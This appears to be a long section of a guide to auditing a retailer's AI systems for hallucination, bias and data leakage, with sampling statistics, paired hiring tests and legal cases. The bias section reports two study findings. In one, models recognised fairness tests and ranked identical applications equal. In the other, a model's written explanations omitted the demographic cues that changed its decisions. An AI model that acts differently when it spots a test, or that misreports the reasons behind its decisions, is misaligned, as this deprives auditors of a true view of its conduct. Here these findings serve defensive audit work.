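The cheapest control is to use a lookup instead of a model wherever a lookup would do. Kalai and colleagues note that a system with a fixed set of stored answers and a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to everything else, would not hallucinate. The retailer can apply this idea by keeping return periods in a table, so that software inserts the correct figure and the model only writes the sentence around it. Questions about electrical safety or legal rights can go straight to a member of staff. To test whether the assistant stays within these limits, the auditor sends it fifty questions that it should decline and counts how many it answers.

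The next control is to ground answers in documents. The system prompt contains an instruction to use only the retrieved passages, and each factual statement links to its passage. The cited source must exist and must support the statement. Ordinary code can check that sources exist by looking up every reference in a database, which would probably have caught most of the invented court cases. Someone or something has to read the passage to check that it supports the statement.

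Many organisations have another model do that reading. Fan and colleagues' checker splits a reply into single claims, searches for evidence on each, selects the relevant passages and determines whether they support the claim. They compared its verdicts with those of two postgraduate students on more than 120 claims. Its verdicts matched the students' consensus 97.0% of the time on whether the source was correct and 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on whether the source supported the claim.

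A checker that disagrees with people about one claim in eight can flag suspicious replies for review, but it can't show that a system's error rate is below 1%. It may also make the same mistakes as the model it checks, as *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* warns. The auditor should ask how many planted errors the checker missed in the retailer's own replies, and what the software does with a flagged reply, since some systems only log it.

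### How much human review catches

When other controls look weak, frameworks tend to add a sentence requiring a person to check the output. The evidence on whether this works is mixed, and some of it is alarming.

For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an AI agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants failed to resolve the defect in 43 of 71 such tasks (61%). In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence in the result four or five out of five. The instructions stated that the checks covered only basic functions.

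Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, but the groups had only seven and six people respectively. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants caught half of the hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one in eleven when a correct task came in between. That last figure comes from six people, so it is only weak evidence that vigilance fades quickly.

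Medical studies also suggest that human reviewers often miss AI errors. Doctors reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. The experimenters made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong, so the size of the effect may be different in ordinary practice.

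*For the record*, a review of tools that write clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers may catch these errors more easily than fluent hallucinations because garbled words look wrong. The paper also warns that omissions are particularly hard to spot because nothing on the page draws attention to them.

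Suppose 40 of 1,000 drafts at the retailer contain a hallucination, and the colleagues who check them miss two thirds of those 40, as the doctors did. About 27 false replies still go out, so review cuts the error rate only from 4% to 2.7%. Review also takes time. A Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 patient conversations found that AI drafts could add to doctors' editing work, as reported in Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026).

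Telling reviewers to be careful is unlikely to be enough. The EU AI Act requires people who oversee high-risk systems to remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on the output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) links this duty to research on flight crews and dermatologists. Such awareness is hard to audit and, judging by the programmers, easy to lose. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research that found that making people think before they accept an answer reduces over-reliance, although users like such designs less. The retailer could require reviewers to look up the return period before they see the draft.

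An approval log shows that someone approved a draft, but not that they read it. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out that when reviewers change almost nothing, the drafts may be excellent or nobody may be reading them. To find out which, the auditor can add drafts with known errors to the review queue, use software to stop them from reaching customers, and count how many the reviewers catch. Review times are easier to collect but are weaker evidence. The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not.

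### Correcting answers already sent

Some errors will get through, so a framework also needs a way to correct them. According to a note in Deloitte's revised report, quoted by Willison (2025), the report was updated on 26 September and replaces the 4 July version. The false references had been in circulation for about twelve weeks by then.

A retailer's errors are harder to withdraw than a report, because they are spread across thousands of private conversations. If one customer complains about the ninety-day promise, staff should search the stored replies for the same claim, tell everyone who received it, decide whether to honour it, and fix the cause. They should also add the question to the tests they run before each change. An auditor can choose one known error and trace it through these steps, noting how many days each took. If the retailer does not keep replies, staff can't do the search,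 so the control is documented but can't work.

### Testing a random sample of real answers

These tests check each control separately. The auditor also needs a sample of real replies to measure how often false statements still reach customers with all the controls in place.

The auditor first defines the population, such as every conversation between January and June in which the assistant made a factual statement about an order, product or policy. A random number generator then picks 300 of these conversations and one reply containing such a statement from each. The auditor checks only one reply per conversation because replies in the same conversation tend to repeat the same error. Customer complaints cannot replace a random sample because most customers who are given the wrong return period will believe it.

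Next, the auditor should write a definition of hallucination before reading any replies. A reply might count as a hallucination if it contains at least one factual statement that neither the retrieved passages nor the order record supports. The auditor should record outdated sources, wrong sources and omissions in separate columns. *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, a plan for a study of hospital documents, offers a model by having physicians sort errors into seven categories, including factual errors, omissions, hallucinations and contradictions.

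Two people should independently mark the replies against the saved passages, then settle their disagreements. The error rate should also use the same unit throughout, either replies or claims. If each reply contains five claims and 12 of the 300 replies contain one false claim each, the error rate is 4% of replies but 0.8% of claims.

If an auditor finds no hallucinations in a sample of 300 replies, the true rate may still be above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of drawing 300 clean replies is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 0.99%, which is the 95% upper bound. The rule of three, which divides three by the sample size, gives nearly the same answer, 1%. The auditor can report that the sample contained no hallucinations and that the true rate is probably below about 1%.

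**Twelve errors in 300.** The estimate is 12/300 = 4%, but another sample would give a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval, which *The Range Shrinks* also uses, shows how far off the estimate might be. With *p* now standing for the sample rate, *n* for the sample size and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

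Here the interval is (0.0464 ± 0.0231)/1.0128, or about 2.3% to 6.9%. The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives 1.8% to 6.2%. It works badly for rare errors and gives an interval of zero width when the sample has no errors.

The auditor then compares the interval with the pass mark that management set in advance. If the pass mark is 2%, twelve errors is a fail, because the whole interval lies above 2%. If the pass mark is 5%, the result is inconclusive even though the measured error rate of 4% is below it, and the auditor needs a larger sample.

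A low overall error rate can hide a high error rate on one topic. If 5% of conversations concern refunds, a sample of 300 will contain about fifteen of them, and even if all fifteen replies are correct, the error rate on refunds could still be as high as 18%. The auditor should therefore draw a separate sample for the topics where a false answer does the most harm. Error rates can also differ between groups of customers, which is a question of bias.

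### Why a vendor's benchmark score is not enough

A vendor's own tests don't show how well the retailer's system answers questions about the retailer's policies, even if the vendor used thousands of questions rather than 300. Those questions covered other subjects, and the vendor did not test the retailer's search, system prompt or document store. A larger sample only makes the estimate for those other questions more precise. The Ontario note-taking tools were tested on the right task, but with only two simulated recordings.

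Vendors can also revise their published figures. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement that the model's stated hallucination rate had changed from 4.2% to 2% by 5.20 p.m. on launch day. The stated rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers represented its best estimate of available performance. The lower figures may well be more accurate, but an auditor who copied the original score for GPT-6 Astra would have recorded about twice the revised rate.

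Benchmark scores help the retailer choose between models if the vendors used the same test, settings and denominator. But they are not evidence that the retailer's own controls work, so they should not raise its coverage level for hallucination.

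## Bias

Bias is systematically worse output or treatment for some groups without justification. Three findings can point to it: the system treats identical cases differently, produces different outcomes for different groups, or makes more mistakes about one group than another. Policies often group all three under "fairness", but a system can pass a test for one and fail a test for another.

Suppose the retailer's personnel department uses a language-model system to screen job applications for its call centre. The applicants are 150 women and 150 men, and the system recommends 45 of the women and 33 of the men for interview. Recruiters then read all 300 applications with the names removed and judge 50 of the women and 35 of the men suitable.

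| What the auditor tests | Measurement | Women | Men |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Treatment | Decisions that change when the auditor swaps the name for one of the other sex | 0 of 150 | 0 of 150 |
| Outcomes | Applicants recommended | 45 of 150 (30%) | 33 of 150 (22%) |
| Accuracy | Suitable applicants recommended | 40 of 50 (80%) | 28 of 35 (80%) |

The system passes the tests of treatment and accuracy but recommends men less often, possibly because it gives credit for shop experience, which more of the women have. The gap is justified if that experience helps people do the job; otherwise, the retailer is turning men away without good reason. The recruiters may then share the same prejudice, and if they do, the equal accuracy only shows that the system's recommendations match their judgments.

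A system can be biased even if its outcomes are equal. For example, it could mark women down for their names and reward them for their experience, and the two effects might cancel out.

### Why the measures conflict

Let *s* be the share of a group that is suitable, *h* the share of suitable applicants the system recommends, and *f* the share of unsuitable applicants it recommends. The group's selection rate is then

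*hs* + *f*(1 − *s*) = *f* + (*h* − *f*)*s*.

If *h* and *f* are the same for both groups but *s* differs, the selection rates must differ too, unless *h* = *f*. In that case, the system recommends suitable and unsuitable people at the same rate, which makes it useless.

Raising the men's rate to 30% at the retailer would mean recommending 45 men, but the recruiters found only 35 suitable. At least ten of the 45 would be unsuitable, compared with five of the women.

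Management therefore has to choose a fairness measure and record it before the first results come in, as with tolerances for error. If the policy requires only that systems be fair, staff can pick whichever measure the system passes.

### Paired tests

In a paired test, the auditor makes two copies of an application that differ only in the name or another sign of group membership, submits each separately and compares the decisions. Economists used this method to test human employers long before language models existed. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) cites an experiment at 108 large American companies in which the callback rate was 1.6 percentage points higher for applicants with distinctively White names than for those with distinctively Black names.

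Only pairs with different decisions reveal a preference. If *b* pairs favour one group and *c* pairs favour the other, McNemar's test calculates

(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*),

and a result above 3.84 is statistically significant at the 5% level. Gao and colleagues submitted 24,024 pairs to GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. In 953 pairs only the White-named applicant got a yes, and in 443 only the Black-named one did. The gap is 510/24,024, or 2.12 points, and the test gives about 186.

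Suppose an auditor submits 300 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's group, and nine pairs favour one group while three favour the other. The gap is 2 percentage points, but McNemar's test with continuity correction gives only 2.1, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. Small paired tests can detect only large effects, but software can submit thousands of pairs cheaply. The auditor should also submit some applications twice, unchanged, to learn how often the model's decision varies by chance.

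The method also works for the customer-service assistant. The auditor can send the same complaint once in fluent English and once with the mistakes a learner would make, then compare the refunds offered.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

American enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four fifths of the highest group's rate, according to *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces many of the laws against employment discrimination, calls this threshold "merely a rule of thumb", and it is not the legal standard for discrimination.

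The retailer's ratio is 22/30 = 0.73, so it fails. To see whether chance could explain the difference, the auditor pools the two groups, which gives *p* = 78/300 = 0.26, and calculates

*z* = (0.30 − 0.22) / √(0.26 × 0.74 × (1/150 + 1/150)) = 0.08/0.0506 ≈ 1.6.

The usual threshold for statistical significance is 1.96. A system with no tendency to favour either sex would produce a gap at least this large about 11% of the time. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.50 to 1.08, so the data are consistent with anything from a serious disadvantage for men to a slight advantage.

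The gap is not statistically significant, which means that 300 applicants are too few to settle whether the system is biased or fair, and the auditor should not conclude either. The finding should report the ratio and the interval. It should also recommend identifying the criterion behind the gap, asking for evidence that this criterion predicts job performance, running a paired test, and repeating the calculation as more people apply. If the rates stayed the same, about 230 applicants in each group would be enough for significance.

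Large samples can create the opposite problem. Selection rates of 50% and 42% give a ratio of 0.84, which passes the four-fifths rule, but with 1,500 applicants in each group *z* is about 4.4, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The auditor therefore needs both the ratio and *z*. The ratio also depends on whether the vendor counts selections or rejections. The retailer's system rejected 70% of women and 78% of men, and the ratio of those rejection rates is 0.90, which looks much better than the 0.73 ratio of selection rates.

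### Error rates by group

Comparing accuracy takes more work because someone has to establish the right answer. For the assistant, the auditor can extend the random sample used to check for hallucination. If false statements appear in 12 of 300 replies to fluent customers and 24 of 300 replies to customers with imperfect English, the rates are 4% and 8% (*z* about 2.1), a difference that the combined rate of 6% would not show.

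An employer never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed. The closest substitute is for recruiters to reread a random sample of rejected applications without seeing the names or the system's decision. The sample also has to include every relevant group. In one test of Ontario's identity check, for example, the vendor left out whole age bands.

### Experiments on hiring decisions

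Gao and colleagues asked fourteen models to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to one applicant at a time for a real American job. The applicants' profiles came in pairs that differed only in name. The table shows the gaps for five models in percentage points. A positive number means the model favoured White names or men.

| Model | White minus Black names | Men minus women |
|---|---:|---:|
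| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

No model released since 2024 significantly favoured White names or men. In the other direction, Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap for Black names, at 3.01 points, and Claude 3 Haiku had the largest for women, at 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models, but the older generation consists of a single model. Changes in later training are a plausible cause.

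The amount of context in a prompt can affect bias more than the choice of model. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found almost no bias in simple tests that included instructions against it. They then kept the same instructions but added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11 in favour of Black applicants, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gap disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

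These gaps consistently favoured Black and female applicants. One might blame the diversity language on Meta's careers page, but deleting it made little difference.

By contrast, *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found higher salary estimates for men. It used twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, with the same work history, education and skills but different signals of sex and ethnicity. Five models, most of them older, estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior personnel expert. The male versions had the higher average in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

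However, the two versions differed in more than the name. The men's version might describe a "decisive" applicant and the women's an "empathetic" one, since people often write about men and women this way. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect of their own, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. The adjectives and similar wording accounted for the rest, so an auditor who changes only the name would miss part of the disadvantage.

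*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), the study with the newest models, found no clear bias. It tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated, ranked, or accepted or rejected applications that differed only in the person's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. List order had an effect at least comparable to that of any group, and candidates listed first gained 0.11 places on average.

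Vohra and Ravikiran warn against treating their result as proof of fairness. They used only twelve base profiles in each field, names were the only signal, and the ranking test in lending and triage was too imprecise to rule out a penalty as large as the one an earlier study reported.

The studies differ in their models, tasks and signals, so averaging their results would be meaningless. They suggest that an auditor can't assume which group a system will disadvantage, and should test for bias in both directions. The test should use the retailer's own model, system prompt, job description and output format, because a result from a bare prompt may not hold once a careers page is added.

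Vohra and Ravikiran also found that the models recognised obvious tests. When a prompt showed four identical applications under different names, the models ranked them equal every time, and when asked afterwards what the request was for, they usually described a fairness test. They also ranked applications equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties do not show whether the models are prejudiced. Varying the quality of the applications as well as the names makes the test harder to spot.

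In one of their side tests, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower, but the two groups were scored on different applications, and the gap shrank to 0.01 after correcting for this. An auditor can check whether a test is able to detect bias by planting a known disparity in the results and seeing whether the analysis finds it. Their analysis estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not distinguish 0.05 or 0.10 from zero.

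### Controls that may not work

A sentence in the system prompt that forbids discrimination is a common control, but it deserves little credit by itself. Karvonen and Marks tested four such instructions in realistic settings, from a short legal reminder to a detailed set of principles, and still found large gaps between demographic groups.

Reading the model's explanations doesn't reliably reveal bias either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the group signal changed, and found that its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. A reviewer who saw only one application and a sensible explanation would have no reason to object.

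Removing names helps only if nothing else reveals the applicant's group. The models in the same study favoured applicants linked to historically Black universities even without a name. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research in which nine models could detect demographic identity from the writing in de-identified résumés. The auditor should repeat the paired test, varying clubs, colleges and career breaks instead of names.

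Karvonen and Marks had more success by editing the model's internal calculations. They found the patterns associated with race and gender and moved them to a neutral midpoint, which usually brought the gap below 1 point and always below 2.5. This requires access to the model's internals, so a retailer that uses one through an API would have to ask the provider to do it.

### New York City's mandatory audits

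Under Local Law 144, employers in New York City may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion decisions unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city has enforced the law since 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*.

The summary must give selection rates and ratios by sex and ethnic group, but the law sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and comply with the law, though other discrimination laws would still apply. If the tool gives scores, the auditor reports the share of each group above the median score, which is of little use for judging bias when an employer interviews only the top 5%.

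Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for the published audits. They found 116 from the law's first sixteen months, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. Some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so the old results were no longer available.

This low rate doesn't prove that the other 98% broke the law, because some may not use such tools in New York and employers decide for themselves whether a tool is covered. *Null Compliance* (2024) is named for this problem, since an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law. The thirteen audit reports collected for that study contained 386 ratios, and 96% of them were above 0.8. Employers with worse results could stay out of the sample, which makes this figure less reassuring.

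In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The city department had checked 32 companies and found one potential violation. The Comptroller's staff found 17 at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department struggled most when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a notice from the Comptroller that 100percentbronx (2025) reposted. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations (DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

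The retailer's own policy may have the same weakness. If departments decide for themselves whether their tools need a bias test, the auditor should pick some of the tools they classed as exempt and independently reassess whether those tools need one.

### Workday and Colorado

Derek Mobley sued the personnel software company Workday in 2023. He alleges that its screening algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, 2026, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*). In June 2026 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the discrimination claims (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply, an argument the judge called "odd" (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*).

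The June ruling lets *Mobley v. Workday* continue but does not decide whether the software discriminated. The defendant is the vendor, and a vendor facing such claims may be reluctant to share its test results, so the contract should guarantee the retailer access to those results and to the retailer's own selection data. New York's mandatory audits also do not cover age or disability, so a clean audit there would not rule out the age and disability discrimination that Mobley alleges.

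Colorado's AI law has moved from preventing discrimination towards informing the people affected. The state's 2024 AI Act would have required users of AI systems to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, but a federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The governor signed a replacement on 14 May.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) requires companies, from 1 January 2027, to tell people when automated technology will materially influence an important decision about them, such as one on a job or a loan. After an unfavourable decision, companies have 30 days to explain the technology's role in plain language. The person can then ask for a human review and for wrong data to be corrected. Companies must keep records for at least three years. Until 2030, the attorney general must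 give them 60 days to fix a violation if it can be fixed.

The detailed rules were still in draft in October. The attorney general's department said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this statement is not binding.

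An auditor can test these duties by choosing twenty rejected applicants and checking what each received and when. If the company passes, that is good evidence of compliance but almost no evidence about bias, since a company can explain a discriminatory decision on time and in plain language.

California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day and are more demanding about human review. A reviewer's involvement counts only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The retailer could adopt this definition wherever it operates.

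### When the organisation has no group data

A paired test for bias needs no personal data because the auditor writes the applications. Many organisations don't know the sex or ethnicity of the people their systems affect, and some take this as a reason not to test, but they can still use a paired test. It can also cover characteristics that names don't reveal. The auditor can change the graduation year to test for age bias, or add a request for an adjustment at interview to test for disability bias.

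A paired test can't measure outcomes among real applicants. To measure those outcomes, the retailer can check with its privacy office and then ask applicants to state their group voluntarily. It would store the answers where neither the recruiters nor the screening system can access them. Some people won't answer, and the auditor should calculate how much the missing answers could change the results.

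Suppose the system recommends 30 of 100 women and 25 of 100 men, for a ratio of 0.83, which passes the four-fifths rule. It also recommends 15 of another 60 applicants who didn't state their sex. If those 15 were all women and the other 45 all men, the rates would be 45/115 = 39% and 25/145 = 17%, and the ratio would fall to 0.44. A less extreme split could also fail the rule. If the 60 were half women and half men, and the system recommended ten of the women and five of the men, the rates would be 40/130 and 30/130, for a ratio of 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide such a failure in New York's audits.

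Some auditors estimate ethnicity from names instead. These estimates are wrong for many individuals and may be wrong more often for some groups. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group behind complete profiles. The answers matched the intended group at least 98.5% of the time for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but only 48% for Native American versions and 8% for White ones, mostly because the models answered that they couldn't tell. Such estimates may help an auditor decide where to look for a gap in outcomes, but the auditor should keep them out of individual applicants' files and report them separately from self-reported ethnicity.

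## Data leakage

Records of ethnicity and disability can help an auditor test for bias, but they could do real harm if they leaked. A data leak exposes information to someone who isn't entitled to it, who may be a stranger, a colleague from another department or an employee of the company that runs the model.

Whether a person is entitled to read a file depends on the organisation's rules, its contracts and the law. Software permissions should match these but often don't, so a person may be able to open a file they aren't entitled to read.

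Information can leak by five main routes, and a control on one does little for the others. For example, a filter on what staff paste into chatbots won't stop an internal assistant from showing a van driver a colleague's sick note.

| Route | Example at the retailer | Main control | Evidence that it operates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff enter data into an outside tool | An employee pastes a complaint file into a public chatbot | Approved tools and an upload filter | Network logs matched to the tool register; test uploads |
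| The provider keeps inputs or trains on them | Customers' addresses stay on the provider's servers for years | Contract terms and account settings | Dated settings for every account |
| An internal assistant retrieves too much | The van driver sees the sick note | A permission check before retrieval | Queries from accounts with different permissions |
| A model repeats its training data | A model trained on old emails gives out a customer's phone number | Removal of personal data before training | Tests with planted records |
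| Outsiders reach the logs | A badly configured server exposes six months of chats | Restricted access and prompt deletion | Access records; searches after the deletion date |

An attacker's hidden instructions can also make an assistant send data out, but that calls for defences against prompt injection.

### Staff and outside tools

An employee who pastes a complaint file into a public chatbot sends it to a company that may have no contract with the retailer. The data has leaked as soon as it arrives, even if nobody there reads it, because the company was not entitled to receive it.

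Staff paste much more than customer records into AI tools. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that source code was by a large margin the most common type of data sent to outside AI models. The finding comes from data loss prevention software, which inspects what leaves an organisation's computers. Among customers of Netskope, which sells such software, source code accounted for 42% of data-rule violations in AI tools, regulated data such as health records for 32%, and intellectual property for 16%. The code often contains passwords. A policy that mentions only customer data therefore does not cover much of what programmers send.

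The most useful control is probably an approved tool that staff want to use. Among AI users at Netskope's customers, the share using personal accounts fell from 78% to 47% over about a year, while the share using employer-managed accounts rose from 25% to 62%. But the share who switched between the two also rose, from 4% to 9%, which Netskope takes as a sign that the approved tools still lack convenience or features.

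An upload filter can catch some leaks, but many filters look for patterns such as card numbers and may miss a customer described in ordinary sentences. In a survey of 1,253 security and IT staff for Netskope's *AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), 46% said that sensitive text usually gets past their controls once an AI has rewritten it. Only 8% said their controls would catch it.

The auditor can test a filter with three files about invented customers. The first lists their card numbers, the second describes the customers in prose, and the third is an AI's paraphrase of the second. The card numbers need valid check digits because some filters ignore numbers without them, which would lead the auditor to conclude wrongly that the filter was off.

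#### Matching network logs to the register

To find shadow AI, the auditor compares a month of network logs with the register of approved tools. Suppose the retailer's October logs show visits to 34 AI sites, of which five are on the register. The auditor should rank the other 29 by how much data staff uploaded, since one person who uploads a customer database matters more than fifty who upload no company data.

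The approved tool that doesn't appear in the logs also needs an explanation. If nobody uses it, the register is out of date. If staff reach it through a phone app that the logs don't record, they can reach unapproved tools the same way. The auditor can check for such gaps by visiting a few AI sites from an ordinary work laptop and phone, then looking for those visits in the logs.

Even complete logs may show which site an employee used but not which account. In Netskope's survey, 88% of respondents could not say that their tools reliably distinguish personal from corporate accounts on the same AI service. An employee using a personal account on an approved site would look compliant, so the auditor also needs sign-in records. Browser extensions need a separate inventory. At the average company in Verizon's data, more than 15% of users had installed an unauthorised AI extension. These extensions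 often collect the contents of the pages a user views, which may include internal pages.

ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) adds a cheaper method, which is to search expense claims for AI subscriptions that nobody budgeted for.

### What the provider keeps

A provider may store prompts and answers to investigate abuse, let users reopen old conversations or train later models. A provider that promises not to train on the retailer's data may therefore still keep it. The contract should state how long the provider keeps inputs, who may read them, whether it trains on them, which subcontractors receive them and what exceptions apply.

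The auditor then compares these terms with the actual settings, account by account. The contract may let the retailer request immediate deletion, but the engineers may never have done so. The marketing department may have bought its own subscription, with default settings and weaker terms. A feedback button may send the whole conversation to the provider under a separate clause. For each account, the auditor should record the clause, the setting, the date and who can change the setting, and check the configuration history for the rest of the period.

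To test deletion, the auditor can include an invented phrase in a conversation, then search for it in the chat history, the data export and the administrator's tools the day after the retention period ends. If the phrase still appears, deletion has failed. Its absence shows only that the retailer can no longer see it. For copies on the provider's servers, the retailer has to rely on written confirmation or an outside accountant's report that covers deletion.

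### An internal assistant that finds too much

Before an AI assistant can search company documents, software usually copies them into an index and splits them into passages. That software often has permission to read every file. Unless the search checks each user's permissions before returning a passage, employees can get text from files they aren't allowed to open. Telling the model in its system prompt to keep personnel matters private is a weak substitute for this check, because the model has already received the confidential passage.

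The auditor can test the permission check with marker documents, harmless files that each contain an invented fact found nowhere else. One goes in a folder open to all staff, one in a folder only store managers can read, and one in a folder only the personnel department can read. The auditor then logs in to the accounts of a shop assistant, a store manager and a personnel officer, and asks for all three facts from each account. Five of these nine requests should return the fact, and the other four should not.

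The five expected successes are needed to show that the search works. If the personnel officer can't get the personnel fact, the index may not contain that folder, in which case the refusals to everyone else would not show that the access controls work.

The auditor should ask each question several times and in different wordings, including vague ones such as "What's new in personnel?", since answers vary. The retrieval log is better evidence than the replies, because the control failed if a restricted passage reached the model, even if it did not appear in any reply.

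Permissions also change. The auditor can remove the store manager's access to the managers' folder and repeat the question every few hours. If the assistant still answers from the folder on the third day, anyone who changes jobs or leaves a project keeps access for at least that long.

### Memorised training data

Models can memorise passages from their training text, especially those that occur many times, and repeat them to anyone who supplies the right opening words. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) defines a model inversion attack as analysing a model's responses to infer or reconstruct sensitive training data, without access to the original files.

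A retailer that rents a general model has little influence over what the model memorised, but it is responsible for anything it adds through fine-tuning, which is further training on the retailer's own data. Using retrieval instead is often the best control, because searches can be restricted according to who is asking. A fine-tuned model gives every user access to whatever it learned, and removing one customer's details may require retraining. If the retailer does fine-tune, it should remove names, numbers and duplicate passages from the data first.

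To test for memorisation, the auditor adds twenty invented customers to the training data, each with a random account number. After training, the engineers compare the probability the model gives each planted number with the probabilities it gives 999 other random numbers in the same sentence. A model that memorised nothing would rank the planted number first about once in 1,000 tries. The probability of three of the twenty ranking first by chance is about one in a million.

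Some providers don't reveal these probabilities. The auditor can then only ask the model to complete the sentences, which is a weaker test because the model may have memorised a number but output it only in response to a different prompt.

### Logs and transcripts

Auditors need stored conversations to test for false or biased answers, but those conversations can contain complaints, addresses and health details. They often end up in a debugging tool that is open to more people than the original customer database.

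The security faults that expose logs are usually ordinary. According to IBM (2026), the most common causes of breaches of AI models and applications were compromised connections, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%). Verizon describes the typical misconfiguration as a data store that someone puts on the internet without proper access controls. Security researchers find most of these data stores, but nobody knows how often someone else copied the data first.

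Deleting logs sooner limits how much data a leak can expose. At 2,000 conversations a day, the retailer would hold 180,000 after 90 days and about 2.2 million after three years. It could keep full transcripts for 90 days, then keep only a random sample with names removed. An auditor could still estimate past error rates from that sample. Records that a law requires, such as those on automated hiring decisions in Colorado, need their own longer schedule.

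ComplexDiscovery warns that retention schedules often leave out the copied passages, saved prompts and numerical representations of text that search systems store. To find them, the auditor can type an invented phrase into the assistant and ask the engineers the next day to locate every copy, including those in backups and analytics tools. For each copy, the auditor should get a list of who can read it, then sample the access records and ask why the people listed there opened it. The auditor can search again after the deletion date to check whether the copies are gone.

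### A salary file that was always open

Suppose a warehouse employee at the retailer asks the internal assistant what store managers earn. The assistant correctly checks the employee's permissions, then answers from a salary spreadsheet that has been in a folder any employee could open for four years.

Whether the answer was a leak depends on the retailer's rule about who may see salaries, not on the software setting that let the warehouse employee open the spreadsheet at any time. If the rule allows only the personnel department and an employee's own manager to see a salary, the data leaked. At a company that publishes everyone's pay, the same answer would not be a leak.

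The underlying fault was in the permissions, so switching off the assistant would leave the file open. But the assistant made the fault much more dangerous. Before, employees had to know where the file was or come across it by chance, and now they can find it by asking a question.

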